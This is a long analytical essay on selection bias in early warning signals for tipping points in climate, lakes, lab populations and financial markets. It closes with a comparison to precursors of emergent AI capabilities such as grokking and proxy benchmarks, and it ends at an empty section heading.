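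The concern with the ice core is that Boettiger and Hastings interpolated the data. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) simulated a noisy record whose samples became denser over time, then interpolated it. The variance rose significantly, although the underlying system had not changed. Ice cores have the same uneven spacing, because deeper layers are thinner, so a sample of fixed length covers more years.

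However, interpolation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the simulated example the autocorrelation fell as the variance rose, whereas Dakos and colleagues found a moderate rise in autocorrelation before this shift. Running the test on the original, unevenly spaced measurements would be an easy way to check how much the interpolation matters.

### Causes that neither model contains

A large deviance can also arise when both models are wrong. One possible cause is slowing down before a smooth, harmless change, and Rietkerk and colleagues describe several others that are unrelated to recovery.

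Some changes in variance and autocorrelation come from the way people record the data. When researchers average a growing number of series, more of the measurement noise cancels out over time, so the autocorrelation rises. Switching from buckets to more accurate buoys for measuring sea temperature also changes the statistics. Some records capture only part of what happens. For example, melt layers in an ice core form only above freezing. When Rietkerk and colleagues simulated a warming climate that was recorded only above a threshold, the variance and autocorrelation both rose significantly. This is a more serious problem for a likelihood-based test than the interpolation example, because both indicators change as the deteriorating model predicts.

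Outside events can have the same effect. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate model's simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include the Samalas eruption of 1257. Autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%, while chance alone might be expected to produce about 5%. However, neighbouring places have similar weather, so false alarms tend to cluster. After allowing for this, they calculated that the affected area would have to exceed 30% of the surface to be significant, so neither rise was significant overall. A researcher who analysed only one of the affected places would not have known this.

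Changes in the noise can also hide a real signal. Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, give the variance for noise whose strength depends on the system's state. If the squared noise strength falls in proportion to the recovery rate, the variance stays constant up to the bifurcation. Boettiger and Hastings allow only one relationship between noise and state, so their test could miss deterioration in a system with a different one.

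Rietkerk and colleagues propose adding the likely alternatives to the comparison, and they cite Boettiger and Hastings' test as an earlier model-based approach. Their worked example uses a simple model of the Atlantic circulation that can either tip or weaken smoothly, depending on the strength of one feedback. They supposed that an analyst had observed a tau of 0.3, which in their simulations was about five times as likely before the smooth change as before tipping. If experts had also judged the smooth change twice as likely as tipping beforehand, the probability of approaching a tipping point would be about 9%. They chose these numbers for illustration, so the result is not an estimate for the real Atlantic. The example shows that a rising indicator can be evidence against an approaching collapse if the rise is more likely under an alternative.

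The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the alternatives. Rietkerk and colleagues acknowledge that if the list is incomplete, the calculated probability of tipping will be too high.

### Other models, tested mostly on collapses

Other researchers have proposed tests with weaker or different assumptions. They have usually tried these tests on simulations because, as *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes, ecological records of the required length and quality are rare. Simulations could easily include systems that stay stable or collapse by chance, but researchers have often simulated only systems approaching a bifurcation.

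Time-varying autoregressive models, which Ives and Dakos proposed in 2012, let the relationship between neighbouring observations change over time, so the analyst does not have to assume a particular kind of bifurcation. This flexibility could also make false positives more likely, because the model can fit a change in that relationship to a fall that happened by chance.

Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, use knowledge of how a system is built. For a single population, they assume only that births increase it, deaths reduce it, and deaths are proportional to population size. They estimate the recovery rate from observed population sizes and birth rates. In one simulation, 15 observations were enough to show a clear loss of stability well before the bifurcation.

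They tested the method on a population, a fishery and a food chain, steadily worsening conditions in each until the system tipped. In the food chain, one of the estimated rates was very noisy and sometimes indicated instability even before the transition. They excluded it because they believed it reflected the prey's response to its predators. They may well be right, but an analyst who didn't know whether the system would tip would find it harder to decide which rate to ignore. The method also assumes that the system stays near equilibrium, which is not true of a population that is falling by chance.

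Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, make fewer assumptions about the system. They estimate the drift, the predictable part of the change from one moment to the next, separately from the diffusion, which measures the random part. They also estimate how the variance of the observations depends on the state. They conclude that the transition is noise-induced if both the diffusion and this variance rise, and that it is some other kind of critical transition if only the variance rises.

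Brock and Carpenter use "noise-induced" for transitions in which the noise itself grows stronger, so the term does not cover chance collapses. In a chance collapse the noise stays the same, so the diffusion would be constant. If the variance rose during the fall, their rule would classify the collapse as some other critical transition, such as a bifurcation. They did not test this case. They always raised the phosphorus in the soil in their lake simulations, from 600 to 1,100 grams per square metre, and always increased the harvest in their food-web simulations.

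Their results also show that a record may reveal little about the drift, which contains the information about recovery. They simulated 1,000 lakes and cut off each record before the transition. Over part of the range, the drift estimate was so uncertain that even its sign was unclear. Sampling more often makes the diffusion estimate more precise, but estimating the drift precisely requires a longer record.

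Researchers have tested at least one newer Bayesian method on the record of Dansgaard-Oeschger warmings, which is a selected record. Bayesian statistics can express the uncertainty in an estimate, but they don't remove selection bias unless the model includes how researchers chose the records.

### Classifiers trained on both outcomes

Researchers using machine learning can train a model from the start on systems that do not tip as well as those that do. Bury and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on simulated series, some from systems approaching a bifurcation and others from systems that were not. The training data therefore included examples of false alarms, which are missing when an analyst looks only at past collapses.

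Whether this solves the problem depends on what the non-tipping examples contain. If they all come from ordinary stretches of a stable system, the network has no examples of a chance collapse and may well classify one as an approaching bifurcation. The developers would need to simulate stable systems until some collapsed by chance, cut those records off before the threshold, and label them as non-tipping. They could also simulate records with growing noise or changing instruments and give them the same label.

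The network's probabilities also depend on what share of its training examples were approaching a bifurcation. Suppose half were, and the network gives a new lake a 90% probability of approaching one. If only 2% of real lakes are approaching a bifurcation, the correct probability is about 16%, even if the network is perfectly calibrated on its training data. Users can correct for this with Bayes' theorem, but they need to know the base rate.

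*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that machine-learning methods can detect tipping points in artificial data, but that researchers have hardly tested them on real data.

### The disputed date for the Atlantic

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen applied a likelihood-based method to the Atlantic overturning circulation, which has not collapsed, so nobody selected the record for its outcome. The case shows that such methods can go wrong even without selection bias.

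Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025), in *Author Correction*, revised their 2023 estimate from 2057 to 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109, because the original code contained an error. The code for checking how well the model fits also contained an error, but this did not affect the date. The corrected paper still reports a good fit.

They assume that the circulation was in equilibrium until 1924 and has since moved in a straight line towards a saddle-node bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation have both been above their earlier range since about 1970, which they take as evidence that the approach is real. They then estimate when it will reach the bifurcation. At that stage they do not compare the model with one in which the indicators rise for another reason. To calculate the confidence interval, they simulated 1,000 series from the fitted model and estimated the date from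 each. The interval therefore covers the uncertainty from a short, noisy record, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. They acknowledge that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work.

The assumption has some support from ocean and climate models. When researchers slowly add fresh water to the North Atlantic in these models, the circulation weakens along roughly the curve that a saddle-node bifurcation predicts. But Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that simple models of the circulation can also lose stability through a different bifurcation, before which the recovery rate falls in a straight line. In the fitted model, a collapse in 2065 means that the recovery rate had fallen to about 56% of its original value by 2020. By a rough calculation, if it had fallen to the same value in a straight line, it would reach zero around 2145, so the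 choice of curve alone moves the forecast by 80 years.

The date also depends on how the temperature data are adjusted for global warming. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtract a multiple of the global average from the sea surface temperatures south of Greenland.

| Multiple of the global average subtracted | Estimated year of collapse | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075 to 2288 |
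| 2 (their choice) | 2065 | 2037 to 2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037 to 2101 |

They chose 2 because it best matches more direct estimates of the circulation from 1957 to 2004. That is a sensible reason, but the figure for a multiple of 1 shows how much the result depends on the adjustment.

Rietkerk and colleagues also object that the most detailed climate models rarely show the circulation tipping, although they add that such models could be too stable. *Key drivers of large scale changes* reports that climate models generally do not show a collapse this century. The warning signals require the slow deep ocean to stay near equilibrium, and Lohmann argues that emissions are changing the climate too fast for that. He also thinks the circulation could collapse in stages, in which case slowing down might precede a partial collapse instead of a complete one. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) put their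 conclusion in their title, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*.

One can doubt the estimated date and still think the circulation is at risk. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which stretch of the record they analysed. They proposed instead tracking the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded from this measure that the real circulation is heading towards tipping. Castellana, Baars and colleagues (2019), in *Transition Probabilities of Noise-induced Transitions of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation*, calculated the probability that random atmospheric fluctuations could cause a partial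 or full collapse. Such a collapse could happen well before any estimated date for the bifurcation.

Nobody can check the method against earlier collapses of the same kind because, as Lohmann points out, there are no past cases of human-caused climate tipping. Ancient shifts are a poor substitute. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes using data from before a known shift to predict its timing, and reports an excellent prediction for the end of greenhouse Earth. But that record was one of the eight that Dakos and colleagues had chosen because they ended in a shift. To find out how often such a method predicts a collapse that never comes, researchers would have to apply it to long periods in which the climate did not shift.

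## What do studies find when they include systems that did not collapse?

In *From patterns to predictions* (2013), a comment in *Nature*, Boettiger and Hastings wrote that nobody had yet used the theory of early warning signals to predict a natural catastrophe. One obstacle was the lack of controls, since there is rarely a second copy of a lake or forest for comparison. They suggested that researchers could instead compare a system with its own past, if someone had collected enough data from long before the trouble started and had kept the same methods since. Researchers could also simulate a stable version of the system, as in the likelihood-based test. Boettiger described the piece as more of a road map than a critique in *Tipping Points Comment In Nature*.

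A more direct test is to look for the signals in real systems that did not collapse. Some experimenters had done this by 2013, and several groups have since tried it with field records.

### Experiments with controls

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gradually starved some populations of water fleas and kept others as a reference. Four indicators gave evidence of the approaching transition as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before it happened. The reference populations were necessary because the water fleas had not settled into a steady pattern when the deterioration began, which also affects the indicators. Signals calculated from the starved populations alone were less reliable.

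This result was about groups of populations, and a single record is harder to judge. When Boettiger and Hastings used data from one tank in these experiments for their likelihood paper, the trend in variance distinguished deterioration from stability no better than chance.

Carpenter and colleagues (2011) applied the same design to whole lakes. Over three years they added predatory fish to one lake to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake they left alone. Warning signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But the experiment had only one reference lake, so it cannot usefully estimate the false alarm rate.

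According to Boettiger and Hastings, the yeast populations in an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2012) partly recovered after each cut in their nutrients, but took longer to settle as they came closer to a crash. Dai and colleagues therefore observed critical slowing down directly, while most other studies have to infer it from variance and autocorrelation.

In experiments like these, the researchers choose which systems to stress before anyone knows which will collapse, so the outcome does not affect which records they examine. If a control population dies out by chance, it stays in the control group, and the researchers know that worsening conditions did not kill it.

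However, the experimenters chose systems they expected to tip. A population of water fleas given less and less food will eventually die out. The experiments can show that slowing down occurs before such a collapse and is detectable in good data, but they can't show how many wild ecosystems have such a tipping point. Conditions for laboratory controls are also unusually stable, so false alarms are probably more common in real lakes.

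### False alarms in the laboratory

Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, measured a false alarm rate directly. They kept *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, in small tubes and fed each population about 300 prey a day. They then reduced the food to nothing over 10, 15 or 20 days in some tubes and kept it constant in others.

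They calculated seven indicators, including autocorrelation, the variability of population size and the predators' average body size, and tried all 127 possible combinations. To add indicators together, they first put each one on a common scale, using its own average and standard deviation up to that day. They counted an alarm if the total ever rose more than a chosen number of standard deviations above its running average.

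With a threshold of one standard deviation, more than 50% of the populations on constant food set off a false alarm. With two standard deviations, about 10% did, and the detection rate was still as high as 65%. The earliest warnings came 16 days before the bifurcation at the lower threshold and about 11 days before it at the higher one. Data from the starved populations alone would have shown that the lower threshold gives earlier warning, but not that it produces more false alarms.

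These rates come from few populations. Eleven populations on constant food survived the first week, but Clements and Ozgul excluded one because its growth rate suggested it had crossed a bifurcation. One false alarm among the remaining ten would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. If the excluded population had also set off an alarm, the false alarm rate would have been two in eleven, or 18%.

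The researchers also selected among the starved populations. All 26 died out, but the researchers analysed only the 16 whose growth rates showed a clear bifurcation beforehand. They thought noise had probably hidden the bifurcation in the other ten, because they counted only a tenth of each tube. Excluding those ten is reasonable for testing the theory, but someone trying to save the predators would want a warning for all 26. If none of the ten had shown a signal, a detection rate of 65% would fall to 40%.

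The most reliable combination was the variability of population size with the average and spread of body size. Clements and Ozgul included body size because underfed animals shrink, not because they expected it to show slowing down, so part of the improvement comes from a fairly direct measure of hunger. They called the choice of combination preliminary, which seems right, since luck will partly determine which of 127 combinations does best on a small data set.

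A false alarm rate is also incomplete without the period it covers. Clements and Ozgul point out that even a stable system will cross a fixed threshold if someone watches it for long enough. Their records had 20 daily observations. If a stable population has a 10% chance of a false alarm in 20 days, and successive periods are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 41%.

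### Five ecosystems that had all shifted

Field studies that include only collapsed systems can look more encouraging than they are. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) selected five lakes, including Lake Veluwe, with well-documented shifts. They chose 14 measurements, such as the biomass of a group of algae, based on what was known about each shift. Two of the measurements had shifted twice, which gave 16 records leading up to a shift.

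The study tested each of the 16 records for four signals: rising autocorrelation, rising standard deviation, a change in skewness (the lopsidedness of the fluctuations), and a rising density ratio, which compares slow fluctuations with fast ones. In 14 records, at least one signal moved in the expected direction. When the analysis was repeated without the last years of each record, at least one signal again appeared in 14 records, between one year and more than ten years before the shift.

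An indicator with no predictive value would move in the expected direction about half the time. That would give about 32 successes in 64 tests, and Gsell and colleagues found 36. Autocorrelation and the density ratio rose in the same ten records, so the four indicators behave more like three independent ones. By chance, at least one of three such indicators would move in the expected direction in seven of every eight records, or 14 of 16.

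The indicators did not agree much with each other either. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five records, about as many as expected if they were unrelated. All four indicators failed for one measure of water clarity in Lake Veluwe. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of the comparisons with simulated stable series.

Gsell and colleagues concluded that the indicators do not yet give reliable and consistent signals. They also said that they had no control records from comparable lakes that did not shift. Without controls, readers can only compare the result with coin tosses, which are probably too lenient a standard for real lakes.

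### Counting alarms in long-term records

In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) used 126 time series that they had not selected for a collapse. The series averaged 39 years and covered 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. In each series they looked for turning points, where the long-term trend in abundance changed, and separately for significant rises in variance and autocorrelation. They then checked how often these rises coincided with turning points.

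They report 16 true positives out of 170 cases for variance and 19 out of 152 for autocorrelation. The other numbers in this table follow from their percentages:

| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and turning point | 16 | 19 |
| Turning point without a signal | 64 | 61 |
| Signal without a turning point | 90 | 72 |
| Total | 170 | 152 |

The true positives make up 9% and 13% of the cases, but these figures are not detection rates. Variance detected 20% of the 80 turning points, and autocorrelation detected 24%. A turning point accompanied 15% of the variance signals and 21% of the autocorrelation signals. Either indicator would therefore have missed about four turning points in five, and about four in five of its alarms would have been false.

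Burthe and colleagues found these errors in every decade, in every ecosystem and at every level of the food web. Only one series contained a true positive and no errors. In 43% of the series, variance and autocorrelation led to different conclusions.

The results do not include true negatives, the periods with neither a signal nor a turning point, so they do not give a false alarm rate. Without that rate, we cannot tell whether the indicators did better than chance. Detecting 20% of turning points would be useful if signals appeared in only 5% of periods without a turning point, but no better than chance if they appeared in 20%. Dividing each series into periods of equal length and counting true and false positives and negatives would make this comparison possible.

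A turning point is also a much milder event than a critical transition. Only the North Sea had a documented regime shift, a term ecologists use for any abrupt and lasting change in an ecosystem. Burthe and colleagues chose turning points because, in theory, the signals can precede smooth transitions as well as abrupt ones. But a fish population can stop growing because the weather or the fishing changed, without any loss of stability, and indicators of slowing down should not be expected to predict that.

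### Classifying the lakes first

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tried to separate critical transitions from other abrupt changes before testing any signals. They used plankton records from nine lakes and treated the algae and the tiny animals in each lake as separate communities, for a total of 18.

A community counted as having gone through a critical transition only if it met several criteria. Its abundance had to jump at some point in time, and it had to do so in response to a small change in the environment, measured by combining temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. The abundances also had to cluster around two levels, and both levels had to occur under similar environmental conditions, as in a lake that stays turbid after its phosphorus falls.

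Only four of the 18 communities met the conditions for a critical transition, and no lake had one in both its algae and its animals. Earlier researchers had reported a regime shift in Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, but neither its algae nor its animals met the conditions. The animals in neighbouring Lake Monona did, although nobody had reported a regime shift there.

O'Brien and colleagues then ended the records before each transition and tested the signals on 44 series from the transitioning communities and 242 from the others. They tested the usual indicators, multivariate indicators, which combine several species, and EWSNet, a neural network for predicting transitions. The table shows results for EWSNet, with its training data scaled in two ways, and for the multivariate indicator that did best overall. The last column gives informedness, which is zero for a test that does no better than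 chance.

| Method | Data | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% | 0.12 |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% | −0.06 |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% | −0.11 |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Best multivariate indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% | 0.11 |
| Best multivariate indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% | 0.22 |

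The unscaled network gave an alarm for almost every lake, whether or not it underwent a transition. A test on the transitioning lakes alone would have missed this and shown a detection rate of about 90%. In a collection with this mix of series, an alarm from monthly data would raise the probability of a transition only from 15% to 17%.

O'Brien and colleagues also report an overall probability of correct classification, which reached 71% for multivariate indicators on yearly data. This figure is harder to interpret because 85% of the individual series came from communities that were not transitioning, and a method that never gave an alarm would classify all of those correctly.

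To see the methods at their best, O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways of removing trends and seasons from the data and kept whichever gave the most correct predictions in the transitioning lakes. But choosing settings by detection rate alone can also favour those that give too many alarms.

Removing trends matters because a trend alone can raise both variance and autocorrelation. Jäger and Füllsack simulated 12 forms of smooth growth and decay, none of which can tip, with two kinds of noise. Variance and autocorrelation both rose in 11 cases. For example, a quantity that grows with the square of time hardly changes within an early sliding window, so the window contains little but noise. In later windows it climbs steeply, which spreads out the values and makes neighbouring ones more alike. With the numbers they used, the standard deviation roughly triples and the autocorrelation rises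 from zero to almost 0.9. Subtracting the trend removed every false signal, as well as an apparent warning in the record of global surface temperature.

The main weakness of the lake study is its small sample. The 44 transitioning series come from only four communities, so they are far from independent and the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% credible interval for the multivariate indicators that scored 71% overall runs from 47% to 87%. This is weak evidence that the best methods work, though they may still work fairly well.

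### A century of share prices

Financial markets, unlike lakes, have daily records more than a century long. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (2016), Guttal and colleagues searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index for strong rises in variability (Kendall's tau above 0.9) and found 16. Nine preceded a crisis, including the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and seven did not. Every important crisis they listed came after one of these rises.

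If the researchers had looked only at the years before crashes, they would have reported a perfect record. In the full series, just over half of the alarms preceded a crisis. That is a high predictive value for a rare event, but it depends on what counts as a success. The researchers counted a rise in the warning signal that ended in May 1927 as predicting the crash of October 1929, and another that began in December 1995 as predicting the dot-com crash more than four years later. Their list of minor crises also includes one in Israel in 1983, which there is little reason to expect an American share index to predict.

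A fairer test considers how often the alarm was on. Based on the reported dates, it was on for about 22 of the 115 years, or 19% of the time. Six of the eight crises began during those periods, whereas an alarm that was on at random for the same share of the time would have caught one or two. The association therefore seems real, provided the minor crises were not chosen to fit the alarms. All three crashes since 1987 began while the alarm was on, but the alarm for the 1929 crash ended ten days before it.

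But this result does not support the theory of critical slowing down, because autocorrelation never rose strongly enough to cross the same threshold, before a crisis or at any other time. Guttal and colleagues concluded that the shocks to the market had become stronger while recovery stayed the same. In that case, a rise in variance alone can be a real warning.

### Do the signals fail, or are critical transitions rare?

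Field records yield few true positives, perhaps because the signals are poor at detecting critical transitions, or perhaps because the records contain few of them. The lake study gives some support to the second explanation, since only four of 18 communities qualified as having critical transitions. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should rely less on the concept of critical transitions.

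The results from the 126 series are compatible with both explanations. Suppose that only eight of the 80 turning points were real approaches to a bifurcation, and that variance rose before all eight and before eight of the other 72. This would give the observed total of 16, and the signal would detect every approach to a bifurcation, but such approaches would be rare. The total would also be 16 if none of the turning points involved a bifurcation and variance rose before a fifth of them by coincidence.

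Rarity lowers the number of true positives, but it does not by itself lower the detection rate among real critical transitions. The lake study is therefore more informative about the detection rate, and most indicators in it did no better than chance even for the communities classified as having had a critical transition. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess, so some of those communities may be misclassified. Some of the other communities may also have had a critical transition that went unrecognised, because researchers can observe the two levels under similar conditions only if the environment later improves at least partway.

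Such mistakes make a good signal look worse. The measured informedness is the true informedness multiplied by the difference between the two groups' shares of real transitions. Suppose the true informedness is 0.6, as in the earlier example of 1,000 lakes. If half of the supposed transitions are real, and 5% of the other communities are also approaching one, the measured value will be 0.6 × 0.45, or 0.27. That is only slightly above the best result in the table. Misclassification could therefore explain the performance of the best indicators, but it is a less convincing explanation for those near zero, unless nearly all the labels were wrong.

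Sampling may also have been too infrequent to detect real signals. Plankton reproduce within days, and many of the records consist of monthly averages. If a population recovers at a rate of 0.1 per day, observations 30 days apart have a correlation of about 0.05. If that rate halves, the correlation rises only to 0.22. With 100 months of data before the change and 100 after, this difference of 0.17 barely exceeds its standard error of 0.14. Gsell told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that weekly or fortnightly data had made the signals difficult to find, and that she still expected prediction to become possible. In her team's study, however, detection was no better in records with more frequent samples.

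The choice of species adds to the problem because some species show slowing down much more clearly than others. O'Brien and colleagues knew this, but tested individual groups of plankton as if each represented its whole community. Finding out which species to watch requires a model of the particular lake, which few managers have.

Which explanation is right matters a great deal for theory, but less for a manager. Laboratory experiments show that slowing down occurs when a population is approaching a bifurcation, so a failure in the field need not mean that the mathematics is wrong. But the lakes were classified using data from after the shift, so nobody could have known beforehand which ones were suitable for the signals. A manager who applies the signals to every lake will get the low predictive value, whatever the reason for it.

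### Why most published results are positive

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed two decades of research. They picked out 229 publications, from a total of 887, that had applied warning signals to real data. The reported result was positive in 67.8% of the 229, mixed in 24.7%, inconclusive in 4.8%, and negative in only 3.4%.

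The review's statement that the signals detected a tipping point almost 70% of the time is hard to reconcile with the field records above. Part of the difference comes from the review's definition, which counted a result as positive if the researchers had identified a warning. Most of the studies applied the signals in hindsight, so a positive result usually means a detection, with no information about false alarms. The figure is also a share of papers rather than of collapses, and a paper may cover one collapse or a hundred.

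Dakos and colleagues urge caution, citing Boettiger and Hastings on the bias that hindsight introduces. They add that many successes came from simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions, and that journals tend to prefer positive findings. There were 20 positive papers for every negative one, but researchers would produce the same ratio by publishing every success and one failure in 20, even if a signal appeared before only half of all collapses. Nobody knows what share of failures goes unpublished, so this example shows only that the ratio is weak evidence.

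Results also differ suspiciously between indicators. The 229 papers used 65 different indicators, and 44 of them appeared only once. The rarely used indicators mostly had positive results, while variance and autocorrelation, which researchers have tried most often, had every kind of result. An indicator designed for a particular system may work better there, as body size did for the starved predators. But researchers who try several indicators on a known collapse can also report only the one that happened to rise. Testing the same indicator on a new set of systems, including some that did not collapse, would distinguish between these explanations.

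In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) describe the move from theory to practical forecasting as still incomplete. They list prospective validation, which means testing forecasts made before the outcome is known, among the field's critical challenges. They recommend treating the indicators as probabilistic evidence that resilience is changing, and say that even a genuine signal gives no precise information about when a transition will come or what form it will take.

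Marten Scheffer, who did much to popularise the signals, took a similar position after the study of five lakes. He told Resource that a shift can never be predicted, because chance plays a part, and that his group now spoke of indicators of resilience to avoid misunderstandings. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend measuring resilience, partly because a loss of stability matters to managers whether or not a tipping point exists.

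Saying that these indicators measure resilience is a more modest claim than saying that they predict collapse. If variance and autocorrelation rise in a lake that never shifts, the lake may still have lost resilience, so the absence of a collapse doesn't refute the more modest claim. To test it, researchers would need an independent measure of resilience, such as how quickly a lake recovers from a slight disturbance, both for lakes where the indicators rose and for lakes where they stayed flat.

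## Are the precursors of AI capabilities picked after the capability has appeared?

AI capabilities can also appear suddenly. A language model may fail at a task for most of its training and then succeed slightly later, or several models may fail at it while a slightly larger one succeeds. Developers want warning of these jumps, especially of jumps in dangerous capabilities, and researchers have proposed measures that rise before a jump occurs. They have often found these measures by studying capabilities that models already had, much as early studies of warning signals examined systems that had already collapsed.

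| | Ecosystems | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Collapse | A capability that appears abruptly |
| Signal | Rising variance or autocorrelation | A measure that rises before the capability appears |
| Missing cases | Systems that showed the signal and did not collapse | Training runs or tasks in which the measure rose and the capability did not follow |

No published work seems to have applied Boettiger and Hastings' argument to AI capabilities, so this comparison is original and has had no outside scrutiny. The two fields do have some contact, as *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) cites a paper on early warning signals for critical transitions. Howe comes closest to Boettiger and Hastings' argument in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), objecting that earlier work never measured how often its signals appear in runs where the capability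 never arrives.

The usual vocabulary makes the missing cases easy to overlook. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. A list of emergent abilities therefore leaves out tasks at which no model has yet succeeded, just as a list of collapsed lakes leaves out lakes that did not collapse.

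### Progress measures for grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump in a neural network's performance on examples it has not seen. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

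Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network does the addition. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles using trigonometry, and reads off the answer. It does this at five "key frequencies" out of 56 possible ones. They used these five to define two progress measures based on the loss, which is the network's error. Restricted loss is the loss when the network can use only the key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the network can use everything except the key frequencies.

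They calculated both measures for earlier stages of training. From about epoch 1,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat until about epoch 9,400. Both measures therefore began to change about 8,000 epochs before the jump.

The task, network and training method were in place before the jump, but the measures were not. Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies off the finished network, so nobody watching at epoch 5,000 could have calculated these measures. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56, although an observer might have guessed some of the right ones from the unfinished network. The researchers also tracked how strongly the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) concentrated on a few frequencies, which can be calculated without knowing the key ones in advance. That measure rose sharply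 only from about epoch 9,400, when the jump was already beginning.

Researchers would need runs that never grok to measure a false alarm rate. Nanda and colleagues had some, because their networks grokked only with weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) or a similar constraint. But a network that never groks has no finished solution to read the key frequencies from, so it is unclear what restricted and excluded loss would mean for it. This selection is more severe than in the climate records, where anyone can calculate the autocorrelation of a quiet stretch.

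Nanda and colleagues did not commit the prosecutor's fallacy, because they wanted to explain grokking and acknowledged that they could not predict when it would happen. Their explanation also has support that does not depend on timing. Removing any key frequency from the trained network significantly increased its loss, while removing nearly everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The 2008 climate study had no comparable evidence that its shifts were bifurcations.

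*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages. The resulting long lead times are not evidence that anyone could have forecast the capability.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a different signal, a spike in a geometric measure called the commutator defect. Of 13 runs on a language task, 12 grokked, and the spike came before grokking in 11 of them. Only one run did not grok, and even if the spike was absent from it, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate would be 0% to 98%.

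The same work gives a formula for the lead time, 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the training step at which grokking occurs. The formula fits the 11 runs closely by the usual statistical measure. But for the slowest runs, which grokked after about 115,000 steps, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, so the signal would have to appear before training began.

### Proxy tasks chosen by correlation

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, looked for easier tests that could stand in for one that early models fail. Their target was T-Eval, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for tool use, such as calling other programs. Using 17 existing chat models and their base models, they ranked 42 other tasks by how closely scores on them correlated with T-Eval scores. They then checked how much random variation affected the results of six related tasks in eight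 small models, and combined the six into a proxy score.

The 17 models differed in how well they used tools, so the correlations are based on both weak and strong performance. The selection occurred when Zhang and colleagues chose an ability that models already had and then looked back for tasks that correlated with it.

Many tasks would have looked like suitable precursors of tool use. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor, roughly general capability, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores. When better models are better at almost everything, a task's high correlation with tool use is weak evidence that it is a precursor. The choice of tasks also depended on which models were in the sample. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 17 models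 at random, any two draws shared, on average, only about half of their top ten tasks.

They then tested the proxy score on five models they had trained themselves, whose tool use had played no part in choosing the tasks. It put nine of the ten possible pairs of models in the right order. A random ranking would do at least this well about 4% of the time. But they tried three versions of the score on the same five models, and the other two got eight and six pairs right. If the three versions were independent and no better than random, at least one would get nine or more pairs right about 12% of the time.

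The test also did not involve predicting far ahead. For three of the models, Zhang and colleagues calculated the proxy score after 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training, and they seem to have prepared the same versions for the tool-use test. The other two models had identical training for the first 72% of the process, so their proxy scores could differ meaningfully only after that point. All five models scored close to chance on four of the six proxy tasks.

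All five models were also weak at tool use, with T-Eval scores between 15 and 24. Ranking them correctly does not show that the proxy can distinguish a model that will learn to use tools from one that won't. To test that, Zhang and colleagues would have needed models that scored high on the proxy but never became good at tool use.

### Forecasts stated in advance

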